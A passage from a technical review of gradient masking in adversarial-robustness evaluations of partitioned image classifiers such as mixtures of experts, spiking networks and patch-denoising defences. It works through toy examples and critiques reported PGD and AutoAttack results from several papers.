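The first term is expert A's own slope, scaled by its weight. The second is the effect of moving weight from A to B. PGD steps to the right only if the second term is larger.

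| Gate | Weight on B at 0.2 | Slope at 0.2 | PGD ends at | Margin there | Margin at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | +1 | −0.3 | 0.70 | −1 |
| k = 20 | 0.002 | +0.89 | −0.3 | 0.70 | −0.95 |
| k = 5 | 0.18 | −0.82 | 0.7 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

When the gate's steepness k is 20, the network is differentiable everywhere, but PGD still moves left, which is the wrong direction. At k = 5, it finds the misclassified input. The slope at 0.2 changes sign at about k = 10, and PGD moves left for any steeper gate.

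*Divided We Fall* argues that soft gating avoids the brittle decision boundaries of hard routing and improves gradient flow in adversarial training. In this example, that is true only if the gate is soft enough for the other expert to have some influence at the clean input. The clean input is 0.3 from the boundary. The gate's characteristic width is 1/k, so this distance is six widths at k = 20 but only 1.5 at k = 5.

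Softening the gate also changes the network. At k = 5 the mistakes begin at about 0.59 instead of 0.5, so fewer inputs within the budget cause mistakes, although PGD now finds one that does. An attacker who wants to test the original network can keep the hard gate for its predictions and use the soft gate only to compute gradients, which is the idea behind BPDA.

### Why random restarts stop working

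Random restarts rescue the attack in one dimension. Expert B's region takes up 0.2 of an interval of length 1, so a random starting point lands there 20% of the time. The margin there is already −1 and the slope is zero, so PGD stays put and reports a mistake. The chance that at least one of ten starts succeeds is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89 .$$

Suppose instead that the input has n pixels, each with a clean value of 0.2 and the same budget, and that x in the formulas is their average. The attacker can still reach an average of 0.7 by raising every pixel, so the mistake is as easy to cause as before. But a random start raises some pixels and lowers others, so the average stays near 0.2.

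With two pixels, the chance of an average of 0.5 or more is 8%. With ten it is about 1 in 3,600, and ten restarts succeed about 0.3% of the time. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives

$$P(\text{start in B's region})\le e^{-2\times 3072\times 0.3^2}\approx 10^{-240}.$$

No number of restarts could make up for this, but the calculation depends on how the router works. If the router used only one pixel, the chance would stay at 20% however large the image was. Restarts become useless when an attacker must change many pixels in a coordinated way to reach another expert.

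### Random choice of part

Some networks pick at random which part handles an image. Suppose one part's margin has a slope of +3, another's has a slope of −1, and the network uses each part half the time. The average slope is +1, so an attacker who wants to lower the expected margin should move left. PGD with one random draw per step uses only the sign of that draw's gradient, so it moves left and right equally often and makes no progress on average. If the attacker instead adds up the gradients from ten draws before each step, as in EOT, the sign is correct about 95% of the time.

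Athalye and colleagues found this problem in stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in each layer, so every run uses a different subnetwork. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that had made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

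### Denoising patches separately: the case of D3

Designers have sometimes treated the lack of a gradient as a strength. In *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel (2018) wrote that an "ideal defense should be non-differentiable" so that an attacker cannot send gradients back through it. Their method, D3, cuts an image into overlapping patches and rebuilds each one separately from a few entries in a dictionary of clean patches. It then averages the overlaps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Picking the best-matching entry is a hard selection, like a hard router's choice of expert.

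They also had a reason to expect real robustness. If the rebuilt image can vary locally in only m directions out of d, earlier theory suggests that the smallest harmful perturbation could grow by a factor of up to √(d/m). For separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each rebuilt from four entries, that factor is 8. The argument assumes that the selected entries stay the same, so it does not cover a perturbation that makes D3 select different ones, just as the gradient PGD gets from expert A does not describe expert B.

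The tests on ImageNet used perturbations whose ℓ2 length was 6% of the image's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first tested an attacker who knew the classifier's weights but not the defence. Under DeepFool, an iterative gradient attack, the most robust version of D3 kept 64.4% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 69.0%. They then computed the gradient at the denoised image and applied the resulting perturbation to the original, in effect treating the denoiser as an identity function. Accuracy fell to 13.0%, which showed that most of the apparent robustness had depended on the attacker ignoring the denoiser.

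Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues responded by adding randomness. For each patch, D3 used a random fifth of the dictionary and chose at random between the two best matches. Accuracy under DeepFool rose to about 34%. They attributed part of D3's advantage over earlier defences to its large patches, which limit the attacker's search. They did not report any attack that averaged gradients over random draws.

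Much of the 34% may therefore be due to stochastic gradients. Image quilting also replaces patches of the image with clean ones, and Athalye and colleagues had already reduced it to 0% by combining such averaging with a differentiable stand-in. That result does not establish how D3 would have fared against the same attack.

### Saturated gates and silent experts

A gate saturates when it gives one expert almost all the weight. In the two-expert example, a gate with k = 100 is mathematically smooth, but it contributes only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the slope at 0.2. Common 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding that number to expert A's slope of 1 changes nothing, and the computed gradient is the same as for a hard gate.

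PGD uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so a very small gradient doesn't weaken the attack by itself. The attack fails when a larger, misleading term outweighs the gradient, as in this example, or when the gradient rounds to zero. If a gradient shrinks to a twentieth of its size in each of 40 gated layers, it ends up around 10⁻⁵², which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

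Athalye and colleagues associate this form of masking mainly with defences that run a network many times in sequence. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to clean an image before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the whole system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues replaced the cleaning step with a simpler function in the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

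Experts for separate classes can cause a subtler problem. Training often suppresses the experts for the wrong classes, as the Push-Pull loss of the Decomposable Spiking Neural Network does. If all the units in a rival class's expert are switched off and have zero slope, the gradient of that class's score is also zero. PGD can still reduce the margin by lowering the true class's score, but it has no gradient to follow for raising the rival's.

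### Pathways that cancel each other out

In a network that averages parallel pathways, the gradient of the whole is the average of the pathways' gradients. If these point in opposite directions, they can cancel out. Suppose the clean input is 0, ε is 0.5, and the two pathways have margins

$$m_1(x)=1+x,\qquad m_2(x)=\begin{cases}1-x & \text{if } x\le 0.25\\ 0.75-10(x-0.25) & \text{if } x>0.25.\end{cases}$$

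The pathways' average margin is exactly 1 from −0.5 to 0.25, so the gradient at the clean input is zero and PGD does not move. But at x = 0.5 the average margin is −0.125, and the network makes a mistake. An attacker who follows the gradient of the second pathway alone moves right and finds this mistake.

Cancellation can also be a sign of real robustness. If the second pathway's margin were 1 − x throughout, the average margin would be 1 everywhere within the budget, and no perturbation within it could cause a mistake. The gradient at the clean input would be zero here too.

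Exact cancellation is unlikely in a large network, but partial cancellation still matters because PGD takes a step of the same size in every pixel, no matter how small the remaining gradient is. The direction of the attack can then depend on small remaining gradients that poorly predict the loss further away.

### Surrogate gradients in spiking networks

Spiking units present a more extreme case than hard routers because every unit contains an abrupt threshold. To train such a network, engineers replace the missing derivative with a surrogate gradient, usually a smooth bump centred on the threshold. An attacker has to do the same. One common choice, for a unit at distance u from its threshold, is

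$$s(u)=\frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]} ,$$

where α sets the sharpness. At u = 0.5, s is about 0.29 with α = 2 and only 0.04 with α = 20. A sharper surrogate resembles the real step more closely, but it passes almost no gradient through units far from their thresholds. A flatter one passes more gradient, but that gradient matches the network less well.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a surrogate that works well for training may not work well for an attack, since training adjusts the weights while an attack adjusts the input. The surrogate does not affect the trained network's predictions, so an attacker can choose a different one, and keeping the original secret does not make the network more robust.

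Many evaluations have nonetheless reused the training surrogate. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this may create a "false sense of security" and runs each attack with several surrogates instead.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, went further and adjusted the surrogate during the attack. For each unit, time step and image, they keep a running average of the distance from the threshold and set α in inverse proportion to it. Units that stay close to their thresholds get a sharp surrogate and the others a flatter one. They combined this with SA-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size. For an adversarially trained spiking network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the attack success rates were:

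| Surrogate | Auto-PGD | SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Adaptive | 84.1% | 88.4% |

The better search method raised the attack success rate only when it was combined with better gradients. The effect was larger for a network of parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset. There the success rate rose from 78.5% with the training surrogate and Auto-PGD to 98.6% with the two new methods.

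Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks, but the size of the error varies. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding rise for the standard adversarially trained network was only from 88.2% to 93.2%, and for networks that encode images as random spikes, an older attack did slightly better than the new one. Success rates were also still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, so even the new figures may overstate robustness. These networks were not divided into experts, so the results measure only the effect of spiking units.

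*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) argues that some spiking networks resist attack because their gradients are sparse, meaning that many entries are zero. It rules out masking because the overall size of the gradients stays stable. But stable size is not enough to rule out masking. In the two-expert example, the gradient has size 1 at every point PGD visits, and PGD still misses the mistake. The paper also argues that sparse gradients hinder the attacker's search, which is what one would expect if the gradients were masked.

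An unusual training rule can mislead an attacker in a similar way. Some local learning methods replace the weights in the backward pass with fixed random matrices. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) found that networks trained this way seemed more robust when the attack used the same random matrices. They then copied the weights into an otherwise identical network with a conventional backward pass, and its gradients produced much stronger attacks on the original.

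Lin and Sengupta place this effect outside the three standard forms. As with shattering, the gradient is incorrect, but the error comes from the attacker's choice of backward pass, not from the function the network computes.

### Parts sealed in hardware

A defender can also withhold the gradient physically. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) considers federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each holds a copy. A malicious user can use that copy to find adversarial examples, then use them against the other users. Pelta puts the model's first layers in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that the user cannot read. The attacker can compute the gradient back to the enclave, but not through it to the pixels. Sealing only a middle layer would not work, because the attacker could still read the correct gradients on the side nearer the input.

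Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta on CIFAR-10 with two large image classifiers, a vision transformer and a convolutional network, choosing one at random for each image. A ten-step gradient attack cut the pair's accuracy from 99.3% to 27.2%. With the first layers of both models sealed, accuracy under attack was 98.8%, about the same as under random noise.

The attacker in this test was weak because it replaced the missing part of the gradient with a randomly initialised function that it never trained. Queyrut and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a stand-in for the sealed layers, and call this a fundamental pitfall of gradient masking. They argue that a real attacker may lack the time and resources to do this before the next version of the model arrives. They also mention that an attacker might guess the sealed layers from publicly available models, unless the defender trains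 new ones.

Sealing the layers does not change the model's predictions, so any adversarial image from the unsealed test would also fool the sealed model. Its true robust accuracy at that budget is therefore still no higher than about 27%. The enclave only makes such images harder to find, which may be useful in practice.

Sealing only one model redirected the attack to the other, whose gradient was the only one it could still compute. When Queyrut and colleagues sealed the transformer alone, it kept 99.2% accuracy, while the convolutional network fell from 25.2% to 0.3%. The pair's average accuracy rose to 49.7%, even though the convolutional network was now almost completely defenceless.

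## Results of standard attacks on partitioned networks

Researchers have run FGSM and PGD on several partitioned networks, nearly all mixtures of experts. Most of these studies compare the mixture with an undivided network under the same attack. That comparison is fair only if the attack works about equally well on both, and a router can make it much less effective on the mixture. One way to check the attack is to run it on an ordinary undefended network, whose accuracy should fall to about zero at the usual perturbation budgets.

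### V-MoE on ImageNet

The largest network in these studies is V-MoE, on which Puigcerver and colleagues tested their theory of when a mixture is less sensitive than a dense model. V-MoE is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. In every second layer, 32 experts replace the usual feedforward block, and a router picks two of them for each token. Patches of the same image can therefore go to different experts. The dense comparison model, ViT-B/32, has the same structure without the experts. Both models were trained first on JFT-300M, a private image dataset, and then on ImageNet.

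Under 40 steps of PGD, V-MoE made fewer mistakes than the dense model over a wide range of budgets. Part of this gap existed before the attack, since V-MoE's error on clean ImageNet images was 17.8% and the dense model's was 19.3%. V-MoE also made fewer mistakes over a wide range of budgets after adversarial training, which raised the clean error to 49.8% for V-MoE and 51.7% for the dense model.

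The PGD in this experiment was fairly weak. Puigcerver and colleagues started from the clean image and took 40 steps of size ε/40, so a pixel can reach the limit of ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. If five steps go the other way, the pixel ends at (35 − 5)/40, or 75%, of the allowed change. With the more common step size of ε/4, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, which leaves plenty of steps to reverse the change.

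They therefore repeated the test with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, which caused only slightly more errors and did not change the ranking of the models. On JFT-300M at a budget of 0.001, the dense model's top prediction was wrong for 75.7% of images under Auto-PGD, 74.4% under PGD and 60.7% with no attack.

Auto-PGD changed the routing much more than PGD did. Puigcerver and colleagues compared the set of experts that each token used before the attack with the set it used after. They divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in either set, and subtracted the average from 1. In one of the early layers, this rate of change peaked at about 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under Auto-PGD. The measure is 2/3 for a token that keeps one of its two experts and 1 for a token that loses both, so an average of 0.5 means that between half and three-quarters of the tokens lost at least one expert.

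Auto-PGD caused many more router switches but did not uncover the mistakes that those switches should have revealed if V-MoE's advantage came from masking by the router. This is some evidence against such masking, but it is not conclusive, because Auto-PGD still computes its gradient only through the experts active at each step, and the switches it caused may not have been the harmful ones.

Puigcerver and colleagues also attacked the router through its balancing loss, an extra training term that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly. Each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens and ignores the rest, so an attacker who crowds many tokens into a few experts might make the network lose information. They ran PGD on the sum of the classification loss and the balancing loss, and found no significant advantage for the attacker. However, they kept the balancing loss at its training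 weight of 0.005, so the classification loss probably determined the direction of nearly every step. An attack with a much larger weight would have been a better test of whether crowding is possible.

V-MoE needs 12.4 billion operations per image, about 39% more than the dense model's 8.9 billion, so the paper's description of the two as equal in computation is only roughly true. A larger dense model that roughly matched V-MoE under attack needed 17.9 billion. The paper includes no dense model at 12.4 billion, which would have been the fairest comparison and might have closed some of the gap.

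Versions of V-MoE with fewer experts come closer to a controlled test. The version with two experts sends every token to both, so the router doesn't select between them, and it uses almost the same compute as the version with 32. On JFT-300M, robustness improved as the number of experts rose from 2 to 16 and then levelled off. Clean precision also rose, from 40.5% to 43.6%, so some of the improvement may reflect a better classifier. On ImageNet, all versions with more than two experts did about equally well under attack, although their total size ranged from 187 million to 981 million parameters. Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that the additional experts became redundant there.

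These experiments support a modest advantage for V-MoE against gradient attacks. They do not include repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a small gap between two curves is due to chance.

### Adversarial training with a router

Adversarial training is harder for a mixture than for an ordinary network because the router and the experts both have to withstand the attack. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined the two separately. In their design, each expert is a subset of the channels in one convolutional layer, and each layer has its own router. Together, the routers select a path through the network that differs from image to image.

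The first network tested was an undefended mixture of experts based on ResNet-18, with hard routers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% under 50-step PGD, so dividing it into experts gave it no protection. The result also shows that hard routing doesn't always mask gradients enough to stop PGD from finding adversarial examples.

Conventional adversarial training left the mixture less robust than a small dense network the size of a single path, even though the whole mixture has many more parameters. To find out why, Chen and colleagues trained only the routers against attacks and kept the experts' weights fixed. With paths half the width of the full network, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 37.64%, while the small dense network reached 47.68% with adversarial training.

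On the network with trained routers, the perturbation left every routing choice unchanged for 76.27% of the test images. It still fooled the classifier on more than half of these images. Most of the remaining weakness was therefore in the experts, which the attacker could make fail without changing the path.

The rise to 37.64% is surprising for a network whose experts had no protection. The routers may have learned to pick paths that respond less to small changes. But they were both trained and tested against PGD, so they may also have learned to pick paths that make its gradient misleading. A PGD test alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

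When Chen and colleagues then trained the experts too, the whole network became more robust but the routers became less so. Their solution, AdvMoE, alternates between training the routers and training the experts, so that each can adjust to changes in the other. They report that AdvMoE improves robustness by 1–4% over the full dense network while cutting the computation needed for inference by more than half. By these figures, the main benefit of dividing the network is efficiency. Two later studies tested AdvMoE with their own code and got much less consistent results.

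Pavlitska and colleagues left most of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 undivided, using sets of experts in place of either single convolutional layers or whole residual blocks (small groups of layers with a shortcut around them). They tested the networks on CIFAR-100 with 20-step PGD and Auto-PGD. The experts brought little or no improvement under normal training, but under adversarial training the networks with experts were clearly more robust than the baseline, and clean accuracy held steady or rose slightly.

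The experts worked best near the end of the network, where a single block of experts did better than two. One would expect the opposite if the main benefit came from dividing the vulnerable early layers. In these networks, however, adversarial training also strengthened the shared layers before the experts, so the experts did not have to compensate for weak early layers.

Robustness also improved with the number of experts up to about eight, then declined, perhaps because each expert saw too few images during training. Using two experts per image instead of one helped, but using more than two added little.

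Pavlitska and colleagues removed the router, sent every image to one fixed expert, and repeated the attack. In three of the five ResNet-18 versions trained with a balancing loss called the switch loss, a group of single experts was more robust than the complete mixture. The best groups kept roughly 25% accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 percentage points more than an undivided baseline.

A network with one fixed expert has no router to mask its gradients. If the router had been the only reason for the mixture's good scores, removing it should have reduced robust accuracy for every expert. The higher scores without it therefore suggest that adversarial training produced some real improvement. They also weaken the case for partitioning, because a network with one fixed expert is an ordinary undivided network at test time. Partitioning seems to have been more useful here for training a robust network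 than for running one.

Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that some experts may beat the whole mixture because they received more adversarial training. The switch loss failed to spread images evenly across the experts, and most images went to a few of them. This can explain the result only if attacks cause some images to be routed to other experts, since an expert that handled every image would score the same as the mixture. Some of the best experts' advantage may also be luck, since they were picked from 4, 16 or 32. The paper doesn't give the budget ε for its attacks, so its percentages cannot be compared with those of other studies.

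### Attacking the experts alone

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* contains the clearest evidence that PGD can fail badly on a mixture. The network has four complete ResNet-18 classifiers as experts and a small router that picks one per image. It was trained only on clean images and classified 92.14% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

The paper computes perturbations in three ways, all with ε = 8/255. The attack on the whole network uses the gradient through both the router and the experts. The attack on the experts holds the routing weights at their values for the clean image and perturbs the image to make the experts fail. The attack on the router holds the experts' outputs fixed and perturbs the image to change the routing. Each perturbed image then goes through the complete network. The table gives the accuracy under 50-step PGD and under AutoAttack, a fixed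 suite of attacks.

| Target of the attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 52.54% | 14.25% |
| Experts only | 3.11% | 2.95% |
| Router only | 54.67% | 55.20% |

The paper concludes that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router, which is a reasonable reading of the difference between the last two rows. But because the complete network classifies every altered image, 3.11% is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy. PGD on the whole network therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 49% of the test images. The attack on the experts found them with the same budget and number of steps.

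This is gradient masking in an undefended mixture, and the router is the likely cause. In the paper's formula, the network multiplies each expert's output by its routing weight. Suppose the chosen expert gives the true class a score of 5 and a rival class a score of 1, and the attack lowers the expert's weight from 0.9 to 0.5. The weighted scores fall from 4.5 and 0.9 to 2.5 and 0.5. With only these two classes, the standard classification loss rises from 0.027 to 0.127, nearly five times as much, but the true class still wins. PGD works by raising the loss, so it may have used its steps to make the network less confident rather than wrong. PGD gave similar results on the whole network (52.54%) and on the router alone (54.67%), which fits this explanation, but the paper does not test it.

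In a further test, the attacker replaced the choice of a single expert with a weighted average of all four, but only to compute the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy on the original network to 46.02%, compared with 3.11% when the attacker left the router out. The missing derivative of the router's hard choice therefore accounts for only a small part of PGD's failure.

The size of the error depends on the network. For a mixture of vision transformers on TinyImageNet with ε = 2/255, accuracy was 34.53% under PGD on the whole network and 29.21% under PGD on the experts alone. AutoAttack on the whole network reduced accuracy to 14.24%, so PGD on the experts was not the strongest attack here.

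The attack on the router optimizes the perturbation only to change the routing, not to make the expert that receives the image misclassify it, so the high accuracy under this attack does not show that the router is secure. The attack still lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 37 percentage points.

The paper's remedy for weak experts, RT-ER, combines adversarial training with extra training of the second-ranked expert. On CIFAR-10, the paper compares RT-ER with AdvMoE and with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy:

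| Training method | PGD on whole network | AutoAttack on whole network |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.54% | 38.90% |
| AdvMoE | 58.67% | 44.17% |
| RT-ER | 69.09% | 54.36% |

AutoAttack lowers all three results by about 14 or 15 points and leaves RT-ER about 10 points ahead of AdvMoE. The ranking is therefore more credible than the PGD figures. The clean accuracy of RT-ER is 77.81% in the PGD test but 75.92% in the AutoAttack test. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so the two tests may have used different trained versions.

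The same paper combines a standard mixture with a robust one by taking a weighted average of their outputs, with a weight of 0.7 on the robust mixture. After joint training, this dual model reached 92.29% clean accuracy and 74.62% under PGD, which would be an unusually good combination. But its accuracy was only 54.55% under AutoAttack, and 45.55% when AutoAttack targeted only the standard mixture. Without joint training, the dual model's accuracy was 67.81% under PGD, 33.64% under AutoAttack, and 14.34% when AutoAttack targeted only the standard mixture.

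### Nine experts with a soft router

*Divided We Fall* reports some of the highest PGD scores for a partitioned network. The system contains nine ResNet-18 experts and a router with four fully connected layers. The router assigns a weight to every expert based on the raw image, and the system adds up the experts' weighted scores. In training, one expert starts on clean images, four on FGSM images and four on PGD images. Finally, all the experts and the router are trained together on all three kinds of image.

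The strength of the attacks varies during training to stop the system from adapting to one particular attack. For FGSM, ε is a random value from 0.01 to 0.09, and for PGD the number of steps is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. But the tests use the same values of ε and numbers of steps, so they mostly measure resistance to attacks the system has already seen.

On CIFAR-10, the system's clean accuracy is 91.19%, averaged over five training runs. Under PGD with ε = 8/255, its accuracy is 65.51% after 10 steps, 64.37% after 50, and 64.2% with 100 steps and three restarts. Accuracy is almost the same on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, at 92.35% on clean images and 63.88% after 50 steps.

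The paper argues that these scores do not come from gradient masking, because its attacks compute the gradient through every expert, the router and the final loss, and the soft router means this gradient exists everywhere. But a gradient that exists everywhere can still mislead an attack. In the two-expert example with a steep soft gate, the gradient was also complete and correct, and PGD still moved away from the mistake.

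The paper also argues that masking is inconsistent with the steady fall in accuracy as ε and the number of PGD steps increase. A rise in accuracy under a stronger attack would be a warning sign, but a steady fall is weak evidence that the attack is working well. A larger ε allows a greater number of harmful perturbations, so even a poor search will usually find more of them.

The paper also correctly points out that the trained system has no randomness, so averaging gradients over several runs would change nothing. This rules out masking by random gradients, but it also means that the test labelled "adaptive PGD" adds very little. That test differs from ordinary PGD only in allowing such averaging, and it uses a single sample. In practice it is PGD with 100 steps, and its result of 64.32% is almost identical to the 64.37% at 50 steps.

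### The undefended networks in the same table

The strongest reason to doubt the 64% is the accuracy of the undefended networks in the paper's tables. *Divided We Fall* reports that eight conventional networks with no defence keep between 36.95% and 46.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD. Four undefended networks on SVHN keep between 44.14% and 48.52%.

These figures are much too high. At the same budget on CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues measured 0% for a conventional network. The undefended mixture that Chen and colleagues tested with 50-step PGD also fell to 0%. The networks in *Divided We Fall* are standard designs such as VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with no router or other component that might mask their gradients, so the attack, as the paper ran it, was most likely weak. The paper does not draw this inference from its table, and presents the gap between these networks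 and its own system as evidence of robustness.

A second anomaly points the same way. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, 50 steps, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 92.35% | 40.97% | 36.95% |
| DenseNet-169, undefended | 95.10% | 48.63% | 46.81% |
| ResNet-18, trained on FGSM | 89.22% | 48.37% | 58.13% |
| ResNet-18, trained on PGD | 87.99% | 41.46% | 58.26% |
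| AdvMoE | 88.27% | 40.88% | 44.01% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 81.69% | 60.27% | 62.31% |
| *Divided We Fall* | 91.19% | 74.76% | 64.37% |

The PGD budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, slightly more than the FGSM budget of 0.03. If both budgets use the same scale, every image that FGSM produces also lies within the PGD budget. For the ResNet-18 trained on PGD, accuracy is 41.46% after a single FGSM step but 58.26% after 50 PGD steps. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 16.8% of the images. It was also weaker than FGSM on three of the other defended networks.

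One possible cause is normalisation, a routine step that subtracts the average from each colour channel and divides by its standard deviation, here about 0.2. The paper does not say whether the attack changes the image before or after this step. If the attack came after it, a change of 8/255 in the normalised image would be a change of only about

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 0.2 = \frac{1.6}{255}$$

in the original pixels. The attacker would then have a fifth of the stated budget, which could explain why so many images survived on the undefended networks.

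The paper also reports limiting attacked images to values between 0 and 1. That range is correct for original pixels, but normalised pixels can be negative or well above 1. If the limit were applied after normalisation, it would raise every value below the channel's average to the average and cut off the brightest values. This would badly distort the images even at a tiny ε. It would fit the results for the undefended VGG-19, whose accuracy drops from 93.18% on clean images to 52.08% under FGSM at ε = 0.01, and then only to 48.52% when ε triples. Networks trained on attacked images would also have trained on this distortion, which would give them an advantage that had little to do with robustness.

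Normalisation cannot fully explain the results if the paper treated both attacks the same way, because a smaller budget for both would not make a one-step attack stronger than a fifty-step one. The two attacks may have used different scales, or PGD may have got stuck on some networks. Only the code could settle this. The normalisation constants listed for CIFAR-10 and SVHN also appear to be swapped, although the paper says it did not interchange the two procedures. A swap would hardly affect the attack's strength, because the standard deviations for the two datasets are nearly equal.

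AdvMoE's results on SVHN show that a stable PGD score can be misleading. Its accuracy was 43.31% after 30 steps, 43% after 40 and 42.68% after 50, so the attack seemed to have converged. But accuracy was 8.33% with 100 steps, and 8.13% with 100 steps and three restarts. Since the restarts made almost no difference, either the extra steps found adversarial examples for another third of the images, or something else changed between the tests. On CIFAR-10, the same increase in steps lowered AdvMoE's accuracy by only about half a point. The paper does not discuss the drop on SVHN.

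All the networks in the paper faced the same attacks, and its own system came first in every test. This ranking can be correct even if the attacks were weak, as long as they were equally weak against every network. That assumption is doubtful for mixtures. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, PGD overestimated the accuracy of the undefended mixture by 49 points, but that of the adversarially trained ones by about 15.

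Even if the ranking is right, it does not show that partitioning caused the improvement. The two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks were each trained on one type of attack at one budget, while the nine-expert system was trained on a mixture of attacks at many strengths. This alone could explain much of the difference under FGSM at ε = 0.09, where the system keeps 41.24% accuracy and the two networks keep less than 10%. The system also uses about nine times as much computation as a single network. Testing one ResNet-18 with the same varied training, and an equal-weight average of nine such networks with no router, would help separate these effects. *Divided We Fall* includes neither control and leaves tests of the individual components to future work because of the resources they require.

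The comparison with Synergy-of-Experts, an earlier defence that sends each image to a single expert, is also closer than it looks. Under 50-step PGD, the new system's accuracy is 64.37% and that of Synergy-of-Experts is 62.31%, but the new system has a much higher clean accuracy. It keeps about 71% of that clean accuracy under attack, while Synergy-of-Experts keeps about 76% of its own. The new system's results also vary between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the paper includes only one run of Synergy-of-Experts.

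The 64% is therefore a valid upper bound on the system's robust accuracy only if the attack stayed within the stated budget and did not distort the images in other ways. The true figure could be much lower. Subtracting the roughly 40% accuracy that the undefended networks kept would not correct the estimate, because a properly working attack would not lower every network's accuracy by the same amount.

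### When FGSM fails and PGD succeeds

FGSM did better than PGD on some networks in *Divided We Fall*, but the usual problem is the reverse: a network withstands FGSM and fails against PGD. Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, provides an example from a design that divides the input space among individual units instead of experts. An ordinary unit can respond to inputs at any distance. A finite Gaussian neuron multiplies the ordinary response by

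$$g(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i (x_i-c_i)^2\right),$$

which is close to 1 near a centre c and falls towards zero further away. The width σ determines how far the unit's region extends. Training adds a penalty on σ, so the regions shrink until they cover little more than the data.

Grezes tested several versions on 10,000 MNIST images. An FGSM attack counted as successful only if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one that the network gave with confidence above 0.5. No attack succeeded at any budget against one version trained for 100 epochs with a strong penalty on σ, while an ordinary network remained vulnerable at every budget.

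The count makes the defence look better than it is. On the attacked images, every output of the network was zero, so it made no prediction. Abstaining may be safer than a confident mistake, but these images would not count as correct under the usual definition of robust accuracy. The outputs fell to zero even at the smallest budget, a change of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Random changes could have the same effect, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the network from working could do so easily.

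FGSM is also poorly suited to this design. It changes almost every pixel by the full ε, which moves the image as far from its starting point as the limit allows, up to a straight-line distance of 28ε for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Units with a limited range are most likely to be inactive at that distance. PGD can stop at smaller changes, where the units are still active and might lead to the wrong class.

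For a harder test, Grezes used short recordings of 30 spoken words and a convolutional network. Several versions with finite Gaussian neurons had about the same test accuracy as the ordinary network, 84–86%. PGD with up to 50 steps fooled them as reliably as it fooled the ordinary network. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. Most of the versions with finite Gaussian neurons resisted it better than the ordinary network, but one that had trained for longer did worse.

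The data, the network and the attack all changed between the MNIST experiments and the speech experiments, which used PGD, so the results do not quite show that the protection on MNIST was only apparent. For example, the units in the speech networks may have had wider regions, since one version still made confident predictions on white noise after one epoch of retraining. Running PGD on the MNIST networks would have separated the effect of the attack from those of the data and the network, but Grezes did not do this.

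## Warning signs of gradient masking and automatic attack suites

One undefended mixture of experts kept 52.54% accuracy under PGD, but its true robust accuracy was at most 2.95%. Evaluators cannot detect such an error from the PGD score alone, so they compare the results of different attacks, run standard attack suites, or try the attack on a network they have deliberately made vulnerable.

### Five warning signs

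Athalye and colleagues describe five results that should make an evaluator suspect masked gradients. None of them should occur if the attack finds most of the adversarial examples that exist.

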